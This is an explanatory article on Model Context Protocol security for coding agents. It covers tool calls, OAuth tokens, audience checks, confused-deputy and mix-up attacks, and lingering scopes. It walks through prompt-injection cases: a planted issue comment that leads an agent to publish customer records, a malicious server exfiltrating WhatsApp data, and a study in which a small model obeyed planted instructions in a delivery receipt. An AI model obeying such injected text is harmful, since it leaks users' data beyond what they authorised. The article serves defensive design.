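# Connecting coding agents to tool servers over the Model Context Protocol: credentials, network access, revocation and audit traces

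## How a coding agent connects to a tool server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside programs and data. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One common use is in coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop. It reads files, calls tools, takes in the results and picks a next step until it stops. MCP gives it a common way to call tools that other people wrote, such as an issue tracker or a database.

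Connecting a coding agent to a tool server gives the agent a credential, a network path and the ability to change other systems. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency judged that adoption of the protocol had outpaced the development of its security model. The agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), predates the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, which removed some of the mechanisms the agency had criticized.

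### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application in which the agent works, such as an editor or a command-line coding tool. A tool server, or MCP server, is a program that offers tools, which are named functions, each with a description and a list of the arguments it takes. The host creates a separate MCP client for each server, and that client speaks the protocol only to that server. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. A server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to inspect other servers. This isolation applies to the connections, but the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next step, contains the descriptions and results from all connected servers.

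A local server runs on the user's machine. The client usually launches it as a child process, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, with one JSON message per line. This transport is called stdio. It has no header layer, as the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page explains, so the message itself contains all the information about a request. The server takes its credentials from its environment, such as variables the host sets at launch. To end the process, the client closes the server's input, waits, and kills the server if it has not exited.

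The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that clients should not tie the life of a server process to a single task or conversation. A database server that the host started for one run (one task given to an agent, from the user's instruction until the agent stops) may therefore still be active and have its credential during the next run.

A remote server is an independent process that clients reach over HTTP. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) transport, the client sends each message as a separate POST request to a single address. The server answers with either one JSON object or a stream of events that carries progress notices before the final result. A client that closes the stream cancels the request. A server on the user's machine can also use HTTP, but it should accept connections only from that machine. It must also check the header that identifies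 the web page making a request, because a hostile page could otherwise reach the server through the user's browser.

### The example: issue 412

At 10:00 a developer tells an agent to fix the bug in issue 412 of the repository `shop/checkout`. The host runs two clients. One connects to a remote code-hosting server with the tools `get_issue`, `read_file` and `create_pull_request`. The other connects to a local database server with one tool, `run_query`. For the first eight minutes the agent only needs to read. At 10:08 it has a fix and needs write permission to open a pull request, a proposal to merge changed code that the repository's maintainers can review. The run ends at 10:12.

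### One tool call in two revisions

Before the agent can call any tools, the client sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The host puts these in the model's context, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with them. All messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a small general-purpose format for requesting that another program run a function.

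Under the revision of 25 November 2025, a client could not open with that request. It first sent `initialize`, with the protocol version it wanted, its capabilities (the optional features it supports) and its own name and version number. The remote server could assign a session identifier in its reply, in a header called `Mcp-Session-Id`, and the client completed the handshake with an `initialized` notification. Then came the call itself, with four fields in its body:

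- `jsonrpc`, always "2.0";
- `id`, by which the client matches the reply to the request;
- `method`, here `tools/call`;
- `params`, which holds the tool's `name` and its `arguments`.

As Model Context Protocol (2025) documented, the reply repeated the request's `id` and contained a list of content items and an `isError` flag that marked a failed tool call. Once a server had assigned a session identifier, the client had to include it in every later request, as in the sample exchange that Model Context Protocol published with the release candidate in May 2026. The identifier represented what the client and server had agreed in the handshake. An operator who ran several copies of a server had to route each client back to the copy that held its session, and also needed a session store shared by all the copies.

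The revision of 28 July 2026 drops both the handshake and the session; they head the list in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it, and any copy of the server can answer. The agent's first call to the code-hosting server looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
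Mcp-Name: get_issue
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_issue",
    "arguments": { "repository": "shop/checkout", "number": 412 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
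      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "editor", "version": "3.1" }
    }
  }
}
```

The body keeps the four older fields and adds new ones under `_meta`, where every request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The empty braces for capabilities mean that the client declares no optional features. A server must reject a request that lacks either mandatory field, with error code -32602 and HTTP status 400. Developers who copy the sample request from the Model Context Protocol announcement will get this error, because the sample omits both mandatory fields and includes only the optional one, `clientInfo`. The sender can put any name in that field. The protocol does not verify it, and the Model Context Protocol overview advises against relying on it for any security decision.

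Three headers repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool's name from the body. They let a gateway, an intermediary that checks, routes and records calls, see which tool a client is calling without parsing the JSON. However, a gateway might let a request through because the header names `get_issue`, while the body names `create_pull_request` and the server executes that. Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the headers with the body and reject a mismatch with code -32020. Older protocol revisions don't require this comparison, so a gateway that enforces policy by header should also check the version header and refuse requests that use those revisions.

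The `Authorization` header carries the access token, a credential that lets whoever holds it act within its limits until it expires. A server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection, so every request has to include the token and the server has to check it each time. This also applies to `tools/list` requests. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, a server may return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. A code-hosting server could leave `create_pull_request` out of the list until 10:08.

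In the reply, a new field called `resultType` is set to `complete` when the call has finished, and the text of issue 412 follows under `content`. The value `input_required` means that the server first needs something else, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then sends the original request again with the answer attached and a new `id`. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gives the example of asking for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. If a tool fails, the result contains an error message. The client should pass this message, which is also outside text, to the model so that the model can correct its arguments and retry.

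To call `run_query`, the client writes the same kind of JSON object as one line to the local server's input, with no HTTP headers or access token. Servers can still keep data between calls by returning an identifier, called a state handle, and expecting it back as an argument. The `_meta` object can also hold trace identifiers, which link a call to the other recorded operations of the run.

### Tokens, scopes and audiences

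Access tokens come from OAuth, the framework behind the screens where a user lets one application use their account with another. OAuth has four roles. The resource owner, here the developer, is the person who can grant access. The client, here the MCP client inside the host, is the software that requests access on the developer's behalf. The authorization server obtains the developer's consent and issues tokens. The resource server, here the remote tool server, accepts or refuses requests for the protected data.

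OAuth access tokens are normally bearer tokens, which means the server accepts a valid token from anyone who holds it. A refresh token lasts longer, and the client uses it to get new access tokens without asking the developer again. An access token is limited by its scopes, which are named permissions such as `issues:read`, and by its audience. The audience is the server that the authorization server issued the token for, and no other server should accept it.

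Suppose the agent's token has the scope `issues:read` and the code-hosting server as its audience. The agent can use it to fetch issue 412 but not to open a pull request, because no scope on the token covers that. A different company's server should reject the token because the audience is wrong, even if that company also has a scope named `issues:read`. The authorization server ties the token to one audience during the token exchange.

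This framework is optional in MCP. The specification recommends that implementations over HTTP follow it and that those over stdio take credentials from the environment instead. In practice, according to the NSA guidance, many implementations leave out authentication entirely, and those that include it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to create, update or delete.

### Who can cause harm

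Anyone who operates a tool server, or has broken into one, controls text that enters the model's context. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one MCP client to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server's tool description caused the client to expose message data from the WhatsApp server without notifying the user. The description was harmless at installation, but the server swapped it after its second use. The attack worked even though the two servers had no connection to each other. Clients must treat a server's annotations, which are its hints about how its tools behave, as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. The WhatsApp case raises a problem for that exception, because a user could easily have trusted the malicious server on the basis of its first description.

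An outsider can do something similar without running a server, by using prompt injection. This means placing text in data the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction. If strangers can comment on issue 412, one of them can write that the fix must include a copy of the customer table in the pull request. `get_issue` returns the comment along with the bug report. The agent in the example has the tools to comply. It can fetch the records with `run_query` and, from 10:08, publish them with `create_pull_request`.

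The effect of such text depends heavily on the access granted to the tools. According to the NSA, users of the MCP server for GitHub gave blanket access to act on their behalf in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private content and publish it in a public repository. The agency attributes the problem to the tools, but an injected comment could exploit the same access, since the attack requires only one credential that covers both the reading and the writing.

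A thief who copies a bearer token can send requests to the server without the agent or the model until the token expires or someone revokes it. The NSA criticised MCP for leaving the refresh, revocation and reuse of tokens to implementers, and also warned of session hijacking, in which an attacker poses as a legitimate client. Session hijacking is much less of a concern under the July revision. A server that supports only that revision should ignore any session identifier it receives, so a stolen identifier is useless there. Servers that still accept older clients remain exposed to hijacking, and the revision does not make a stolen access token any less useful to a thief.

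An agent can also cause harm when no attacker is involved. While looking for the cause of a checkout bug, it might test a hypothesis by running a query that changes live orders. The request would be well formed and the credential valid, but the developer would not have asked for the change.

### Why the model's choice of call is not a security boundary

The Model Context Protocol page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model discovers and invokes them based on its context and the user's prompts. The model's choice cannot serve as a security boundary, because a security boundary must hold whatever an attacker supplies, and the attacker's text is one of the inputs to the choice. The developer's instruction, the comments under issue 412, the rows from the database and the tool descriptions all reach the model as text in one context. Training a model to disregard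 planted instructions is worthwhile because it lowers the share of attempts that succeed, but someone who can post one comment can usually post fifty, and only one needs to work.

The server also can't detect a bad choice by inspecting the request. Suppose the model calls `run_query` twice with the same SQL, once while tracing the bug and once while following an instruction in a comment. The two requests are identical, including the client's name and the database credential. The server can check whether the credential permits the operation, but the request has no field that records why the model made the call.

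A person can intervene after the model chooses a tool and before the client calls it. The specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them, since arguments can carry data out. This check sits outside the model, but it is only a recommendation, and according to the protocol's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. The NSA adds that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without triggering a new prompt. A developer who has to confirm every `read_file` in a twelve-minute run may also well have stopped reading the prompts by the time `create_pull_request` comes up.

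The dependable limits are those that hold no matter which call the model picks. The agent's token may lack write permission, the database account may be read-only, or an egress proxy may refuse connections to destinations outside policy. These limits cap the damage from a wrong call, but they can't ensure that a permitted call is right. Permission to open pull requests in `shop/checkout` covers a pull request full of customer records as well as one that fixes a bug. Whether the records end up in a pull request depends on whether the agent can read them, on what the model writes, and on whether anyone checks the arguments before the client sends them.

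## How a remote server's access token is issued and tied to that server

Suppose that at 10:00, when the developer assigns issue 412, the host has never connected to the code-hosting server and has no access token for it. To get one, the MCP client makes a few HTTP requests and sends the developer to a consent page in the browser. The model takes no part in this, and the token never needs to enter its context. Most of the checks below exist because the client starts with only the tool server's address and has to learn the rest from servers it has no reason to trust yet.

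The flow is optional, and the Model Context Protocol specification defines it for HTTP only, so it doesn't apply to the local database server. A remote server may instead use a fixed API key or no credential.

### Finding the authorization server

The client first sends an ordinary request, such as `tools/list`, without a token. The server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
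  resource_metadata="https://mcp.code.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="issues:read files:read"
```

The `scope` value lists the permissions the request needs. The `resource_metadata` address leads to a short JSON document, the protected resource metadata:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.code.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.code.example"]
}
```

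Without these two replies, someone would have to configure the right authorization server by hand for every tool server. If the header contains no metadata address, the client tries two standard locations, first one for the path `/mcp` and then one at the root of the site, in the order set by Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026). The metadata document also lets an operator keep sign-in on a separate service, so the developer's password never reaches the tool server. RFC 9728, the internet standard for this document, requires the client to check that `resource` matches the address it called. Without this check, a malicious server could enter an honest server's address as its `resource` and receive a token meant for the honest server.

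Next the client fetches the authorization server's metadata, which lists the URLs where the user gives consent and the client gets tokens. The client builds the metadata's URL from the issuer, which is the URL that identifies an authorization server. It tries the standard OAuth location first and then the one for OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. The metadata also includes an issuer, and the client must discard the metadata if this differs from the issuer it used to build the URL. The client therefore rejects metadata from `attacker.example` that lists `honest.example` as its issuer, which prevents attackers from passing off their own endpoints as another server's.

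These addresses all come from the tool server or from servers it names, so a hostile server can also aim the client's requests at machines inside a company's network.

### Registering the client

The authorization server has to identify the program requesting access, by its client ID, so that the consent page can name the program and the reply can go back to it. Developers traditionally got this ID by manually registering their application with each authorization server. MCP calls this pre-registration, and a client that already has such an ID should use it. But the maker of an editor can't register in advance with every server its users might add.

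For that case MCP recommends client ID metadata documents. The editor's maker publishes a JSON file on its own website, and the URL of the file serves as the client ID:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://editor.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Editor",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
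  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that `client_id` equals the URL exactly, and compares the return address in the client's request with `redirect_uris`. Only someone who controls `editor.example` can publish a file there, so a stranger can't ask for consent in the editor's name and have the reply sent to their own website. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these documents allows an authorization server to accept any such URL or only those from domains it trusts.

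This protection is weak for desktop programs. The editor receives its reply at `127.0.0.1`, the developer's own machine. Any other program on that machine can present the editor's URL as its client ID and listen on the same port. Under the Model Context Protocol security requirements, the authorization server must display the host name of the return address and should warn the developer when that address is local. But the editor and the impostor have the same host name, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. The editor can't prove its identity with a secret either (hence the `none` in the last line), because anyone with a copy of the program could extract it.

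The third option is dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and return address to the authorization server and immediately gets a new ID, without anyone vouching for the name. Model Context Protocol (2025) added metadata documents as a recommended mechanism in the November 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated dynamic registration in favor of these documents, but kept it for authorization servers that don't support them yet. A client that still registers dynamically must now declare whether it is a native or a web application. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that this lets the authorization server apply the right validation to each type. Without the declaration, some servers would assume a web application and might reject the editor's local return address.

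If a tool server's metadata later lists a different authorization server, the client must register again rather than reuse an ID or secret from the old one. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists this rule among the July changes. Without it, someone who had broken into the tool server could list their own authorization server and collect the client's secret. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) explains that clients identified by the URL of a metadata document are exempt because any authorization server can look up the same URL.

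### PKCE, consent and the issuer check

The developer's approval reaches the client through the browser as an authorization code, a short-lived string that the client exchanges for a token. Codes can leak on the way, for instance to another program that intercepts the browser's redirect. MCP clients must therefore use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a long random string called the verifier, *v*, and computes a challenge, *c*, from it:

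*c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*))

The client sends only the challenge *c* through the browser, and the authorization server stores it with the code. When the client asks for the token, it sends the verifier *v*, and the server checks that the SHA-256 hash of *v* matches *c*. A thief who has the code and *c* still can't redeem the code, because *v* is a long random string that can't feasibly be recovered from its hash. PKCE also stops an attacker from inserting a stolen code into the client's own session, since that code belongs to a different challenge. If the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

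The client stores the verifier, a random value called `state` and the issuer's URL in one record. Then it opens the browser at this address, shown here without the usual encoding of special characters:

```text
https://auth.code.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://editor.example/oauth/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=issues:read files:read
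  &resource=https://mcp.code.example/mcp
  &code_challenge=<c>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=<random value>
```

The developer signs in, sees the editor's name and the permissions it wants, and approves. This prevents a program from gaining access that the developer never granted, and because the sign-in happens on the authorization server's page, the editor doesn't see the password. The approval covers the whole connection, so an agent that the developer connected for issue 412 can also read every other issue those permissions allow.

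The authorization server sends the browser back only to a return address that exactly matches one in the client's registration, so an attacker can't divert the code by editing the link. The reply contains the code, the `state` value and usually `iss`, the issuer's URL. The client should discard a reply whose `state` is missing or wrong, since it may belong to a request the client never made. The client then compares `iss` with the issuer in its record, character by character. If they differ, it stops without sending the code anywhere. This check prevents a mix-up attack, described below. It also applies to error replies, and the client must not display the error text if the issuers don't match.

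### The token request and the audience check

The client now sends the code, the verifier and its client ID to the authorization server's token address. It also repeats the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707, which MCP requires in both the consent request and the token request. The parameter's value is the tool server's canonical address, `https://mcp.code.example/mcp`. An authorization server that supports the parameter issues a token with that address as its audience. The client must send the parameter even to authorization servers that ignore it, so sending it doesn't guarantee a token with the right audience.

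MCP leaves the token's format to the authorization server. A common choice is a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed JSON object. The payload of the agent's token might decode to this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.code.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.code.example/mcp",
  "sub": "u-20817",
  "client_id": "https://editor.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "issues:read files:read",
  "iat": 1791367260,
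  "exp": 1791370860,
  "jti": "b71e04c2"
}
```

The client then repeats its original request with the token in the `Authorization` header. MCP forbids putting it in the web address, where it could end up in logs. The tool server verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key and compares four fields:

| Field | The server compares it with | Reply if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
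| `iss` | the authorization server it trusts | 401 |
| `aud` | its own address | 401 |
| `exp` | the current time | 401 |
| `scope` | the permissions the call needs | 403 |

The remaining fields identify the developer (`sub`), the program (`client_id`), the time of issue (`iat`) and the token (`jti`). The `client_id` is better evidence of which program is calling than the unverified client name in the request's `_meta` object, although a program posing as the editor on the developer's machine could obtain a token with the editor's ID. For tokens that are random strings with no readable content, the tool server can request the same information from the authorization server.

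The audience check prevents one tool server's operator from using the tokens it receives at another server. Suppose the developer also connects the agent to a documentation server that uses the same authorization server as the code host. The documentation server receives a validly signed token, and its operator could try to use it at the code-hosting server, which would reject it because `aud` names the documentation server. Without this check, any server that shared the code host's authorization server could act there as the developer, within the token's scopes. MCP therefore requires a tool server to reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience, unless it can verify in some other way that the token is meant for it.

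### Token passthrough

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a tool server takes whatever token the client sends and forwards it to another API. Many tool servers are thin layers over an API that someone else runs, so passthrough can save their developers work.

Suppose a company offers an MCP server for the code host's API. The client sends the server a token whose audience is the API. The MCP server doesn't compare the token's `aud` claim with its own address, so it accepts the call and forwards the token in its own request to the API. The API accepts that request because the token is valid and has the right audience.

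The call works, but a thief with a stolen API token can now take data out through the MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists other problems. Rate limits and request checks that depend on the token's audience stop working. The API's logs may attribute requests to the wrong source, and the MCP server may not be able to tell its clients apart, because it can't necessarily read a token that another service issued.

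The remedy is to use two tokens. The MCP server rejects any token that wasn't issued for it. To call the API, it acts as an OAuth client and gets a separate token from the API's authorization server. The API's operator can help enforce this by having the API check each token's audience and reject forwarded tokens that were issued for the MCP server.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using it on the attacker's behalf. In MCP the deputy is a proxy, a tool server that gives many MCP clients access to one outside API. The small company's server is an example. It issues its own tokens to MCP clients and holds separate ones for the code host. The attack needs all four of these conditions:

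- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the code host's authorization server, whichever MCP client is calling.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves dynamically.
- After the first approval, the code host's authorization server sets a cookie in the browser and skips the consent page when it sees that cookie again.
- The proxy doesn't ask for the user's consent to each new MCP client before it forwards the user to the code host.

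The attack then goes as follows:

1. The developer connects through the proxy in the normal way and approves it at the code host, which sets the cookie.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a return address on their own website.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts authorization for this new client.
4. The developer clicks. The code host sees the cookie and the proxy's familiar client ID, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
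5. The proxy exchanges that code for an API token, creates a code of its own for the attacker's client and sends the browser to the attacker's website with it.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an access token and can now act as the developer at the proxy, and through it at the code host.

The developer never consented to the attacker's client, but the earlier checks don't catch this. The attacker started the authorization and so has the PKCE verifier, and the final token correctly names the proxy as its audience.

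The proxy must therefore show its own consent page for each client before it contacts the code host, and must remember which client IDs each developer has approved. The page must name the client, list the API permissions and show the return address. The proxy must set the cookie that ties the code host's reply to the browser only after the developer approves, because otherwise a crafted link can bypass the page.

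An attacker can publish a metadata document too, so replacing dynamic registration with metadata documents would not be enough. The proxy's operator usually can't change the code host's cookie and may have to use a fixed client ID, so the reliable fix is to require the user's consent for each client.

### Mix-up between authorization servers

A host with several tool servers usually deals with several authorization servers, and one of them may belong to an attacker. In a mix-up attack, the client sends the attacker a code that an honest authorization server issued:

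1. The developer connects the editor to a malicious tool server, whose metadata names the attacker's authorization server. The client records that issuer and creates a verifier.
2. The browser opens the attacker's consent address, which immediately redirects to the code host's real authorization server. The attacker changes `resource` to the code-hosting server's address and picks the scopes, but leaves the editor's client ID, return address, `state` and PKCE challenge as they were.
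3. The developer sees a genuine page that asks whether Example Editor may use their account at the code host, and approves.
4. The honest server sends the code to the editor. The client's record still names the attacker's server, so the client sends the code and the verifier there.
5. The attacker redeems both at the honest server and gets a token for the code-hosting server.

PKCE stops a thief who has the code but not the verifier, but in this attack the client hands over both. The honest server received the client's own challenge in step 2, so the hash of the verifier matches that challenge. The attacker also doesn't need to present a secret, because the editor has none.

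The issuer check stops the attack at step 4. The honest server includes its own URL as `iss`, which doesn't match the attacker's URL in the client's record, so the client doesn't send the code anywhere. The attacker can't avoid the mismatch by claiming the honest server's issuer in their own metadata, because the client would have discarded that metadata during discovery.

If the honest server omits `iss`, the client has no issuer to compare with its record. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires the client to reject a reply without `iss` only if the authorization server's metadata states that the parameter will be included. The client checks the metadata of the server in its record, which is the attacker's. The attacker will leave that statement out, so the client accepts the reply and the attack succeeds.

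For the same reason, the client must compare `iss` whenever it is present, even if the metadata doesn't advertise it. The specification explains this rule as a way to accommodate servers that start sending `iss` before they update their metadata, but the rule also prevents an attacker from turning the check off. The specification currently only recommends sending `iss`, though it expects a future revision to require it. Until then, a user's protection against mix-up attacks depends on whether the honest server's operator has chosen to send it.

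### Enterprise-managed authorization

In a company with dozens of tool servers, every developer must go through dozens of consent pages, and the security team has no central control over what developers approve. Enterprise-managed authorization is an optional extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to work applications. Carleton (2026) announced in June, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that the extension was stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and the Model Context Protocol announcement lists Claude Code and Visual Studio Code among the supporting hosts.

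The developer signs in to the host once with a company account. When the MCP client needs the code-hosting server, it asks the identity provider for a signed statement that this user may reach this server through this client. The provider checks the company's policy, such as the developer's groups and role, and issues nothing if the policy says no. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the statement, or ID-JAG, in a draft internet standard. For the example it could decode to this:

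```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "dev-4471",
  "aud": "https://auth.code.example",
  "client_id": "editor-enterprise",
  "resource": "https://mcp.code.example/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read files:read",
  "jti": "5d0c9a7e",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

The client presents the statement to the code host's authorization server and gets an ordinary access token. The statement's audience is the authorization server, while `resource` names the tool server. The authorization server verifies the signature and checks that `iss` is the identity provider this company registered, that `aud` is its own issuer URL, and that `client_id` matches the client making the request. It accepts each `jti` only once, so a thief can't reuse a copy. Anthropic's Claude products can also sign such statements themselves. Anthropic warns servers to compare the whole issuer URL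 because its issuer URLs differ between customers only at the end, so a server that compared just the host name would admit other customers' users.

Published guidance conflicts on where the access token's audience should come from. *Identity assertion*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's Python software kit, tells the authorization server to take it from the signed statement and never from the client's request. Anthropic tells servers to use the request's `resource` parameter when there is one. Using the signed statement is safer where one authorization server issues tokens for several tool servers, because a client could otherwise name a server that the company never approved. The Python kit also takes the authorization server's issuer from configuration, never from the tool server, so a compromised tool server can't redirect the client to an attacker. The extension doesn't require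 this.

The identity provider decides which tool servers each employee can reach, through which client and with which scopes. The developer no longer approves each server or its scopes. The developer also no longer picks an account, which makes it harder to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. However, if a policy is too broad, everyone in the group gets the extra access, and there is no consent page where a developer might notice it. The extension does not control individual tool calls, so the company's approval also covers any call that an injected comment prompts.

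Clients now declare support for enterprise-managed authorization in the `_meta` object of each request, according to the Model Context Protocol overview of authorization extensions. The protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page still tells them to declare it in the `initialize` request, which the July revision removed. When access is revoked centrally, the identity provider can refuse the next statement at once, but Anthropic's guide notes that access tokens the authorization server has already issued stay valid. Their lifetime therefore determines how long a removed employee keeps access, although the page describes central revocation as immediate.

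## How much a token allows

A token's audience limits it to one server, and its scopes limit what the agent can do there. The client has to request scopes before the model has picked a tool.

### Choosing the first scopes

If the server's 401 reply contains a `scope` value, the client should request the scopes listed there. In the example, the code-hosting server listed `issues:read` and `files:read`, so the client requested those two. If the reply lists no scopes, the client should request everything in `scopes_supported`, an optional list in the protected resource metadata, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. If that list is missing too, the client leaves out the `scope` parameter, and the authorization server either applies a default or refuses the request.

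The Model Context Protocol security guide explains that clients fall back on requesting the whole list of scopes because they are general-purpose programs and don't know which scopes a particular service requires. An editor that has never connected to the code host can't tell whether reading an issue requires `repo:admin`. Requesting the whole list lets the authorization server and the user decide which permissions to grant during consent. The guide describes this as consistent with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

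If a server's 401 reply has no `scope` value, the client requests every scope listed in `scopes_supported`, so that list should be short. Under the specification, it is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functionality, and the client can request more later. But the field's name suggests a full catalog, and the guide lists publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. Suppose the code host lists twelve scopes, including one for deleting repositories, and omits `scope` from its 401 reply. The client then requests all twelve for a run that needs two or three. The authorization server may grant fewer but doesn't have to, and the developer has to judge twelve permissions before the agent starts reading issue 412.

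In the guide's example of a scope attack, a server also exposes every scope, the client requests them all, and a thief who finds the token in a log can use everything it covers. The guide also warns that some users decline a consent page that lists too many scopes. The fallback leaves the choice to a user who knows less about the scopes than the server's operator. The operator could avoid the problem by naming the right scopes in the 401 reply.

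### Step-up at 10:08

At 10:08 the model calls `create_pull_request`. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, but none of its scopes covers writing, so the server refuses with a 403 instead of a 401:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="pulls:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.code.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Opening a pull request requires write permission"
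```

The client responds with step-up authorization, which means that it obtains a new token with more scopes. It requests the union of the old scopes and the ones in the challenge:

{`issues:read`, `files:read`} ∪ {`pulls:write`} = {`issues:read`, `files:read`, `pulls:write`}

The developer approves, and the client repeats the call with the new token. The server only has to list the scopes that the refused call needs, so the client adds the old scopes itself. This way the new token still works for `read_file`, and the server doesn't have to track what each client already has. If the call keeps failing, the client should stop retrying after a few attempts and record the refusal. Otherwise the developer could face repeated consent pages.

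Step-up authorization works only if the model can see the tool, so the code host has to list `create_pull_request` even before the token allows its use. If the host hid the tool until then, the model would never make the call that triggers the 403.

An injected comment can also trigger a step-up, because it only needs to make the model call the tool. MCP doesn't require the consent page to show the call's arguments, so the developer may see only the editor's name and the requested scopes. A developer who expects a pull request around then will probably approve the scopes, whatever the agent has put in the pull request.

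The server's operator decides how much scope to ask for in the 403. The specification describes the `scope` value as the minimum for the operation. The security guide recommends adding related scopes that clients often need together, and permits adding any that the client is expected to need soon. Each addition avoids a consent page later. At its most generous, this is hard to distinguish from bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, which the guide lists among its common mistakes. If the code host's challenge for opening a pull request also includes permission to merge it, the agent may be able to skip the review that the pull request was for.

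### Permissions that outlast their use

The run ends at 10:12, but if the new token lasts an hour, as the first one did, it works until 11:08. At 10:30 the developer asks the agent to summarize the open issues, which requires no write access. The client still has the token with `pulls:write`, so a comment planted in one of those issues could get the agent to open a pull request without a 403 or a consent page. With a refresh token, the client could keep the write permission for days.

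OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it uses a refresh token. But the step-up rule in the MCP specification only adds scopes, and the specification has no rule for dropping them after a task.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of leftover permission by counting the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need at each step of a task, then adding up the counts. If the example is split into three steps, the agent has one unneeded permission (`files:read`) while it reads the issue, one (`issues:read`) while it reads the code, and two while it opens the pull request. The total is four, compared with six for a token that had all three scopes from the start.

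The researchers replayed 12 workflows they had built for storage, communication and cloud tasks. The average total was 26 when the agent received all the task's permissions at the start. It fell to 13 when the agent received each permission at first use and kept it, which resembles MCP's step-up. The reduction came entirely from granting permissions later, since both designs left the same amount of permission in place after its last use. A design in which each permission expired after its step scored zero, but only because the researchers gave it the correct next step in advance.

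They also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it got a delivery receipt containing planted instructions to send another to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where its permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where it had expired. So few runs of one workflow are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, but they show that expiry can stop a call the model has already chosen. Expiry wouldn't have helped if the planted text had altered the approved message.

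### Requested scopes and granted scopes

The specification is inconsistent about which earlier scopes a client should combine with the new ones when it authorizes again. Its section on scope selection says to include "previously granted" scopes, while its step-up rule uses "previously requested" scopes. The two sets differ whenever the developer or the authorization server approves fewer scopes than the client requested.

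Suppose the client had first requested `issues:read`, `files:read` and `members:read`, and the developer had refused the last one. The request at 10:08 then depends on which set the client keeps:

| Old scopes in the union | Scopes requested at 10:08 |
|---|---|
| Previously requested | `issues:read`, `files:read`, `members:read`, `pulls:write` |
| Previously granted | `issues:read`, `files:read`, `pulls:write` |

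Under the step-up rule, the client asks again for the scope that the developer refused, along with one that the agent needs to finish the job. If the consent page has a single button for the whole list, the developer has to accept the refused scope, `members:read`, to get the pull request. The client would also ask again for any permission that someone withdrew during the run.

A client can also lose permissions under the step-up rule. If it found no scopes to request at the start, it left out the `scope` parameter, so its set of previously requested scopes is empty. Its step-up request then contains only `pulls:write`, and the new token may no longer allow reading. The union's stated purpose in the specification is to preserve permissions already granted, so using the granted scopes would work better in both cases. The client can learn them from the token response, because OAuth requires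 the authorization server to list the granted scopes there if they differ from those requested.

### What a scope cannot express

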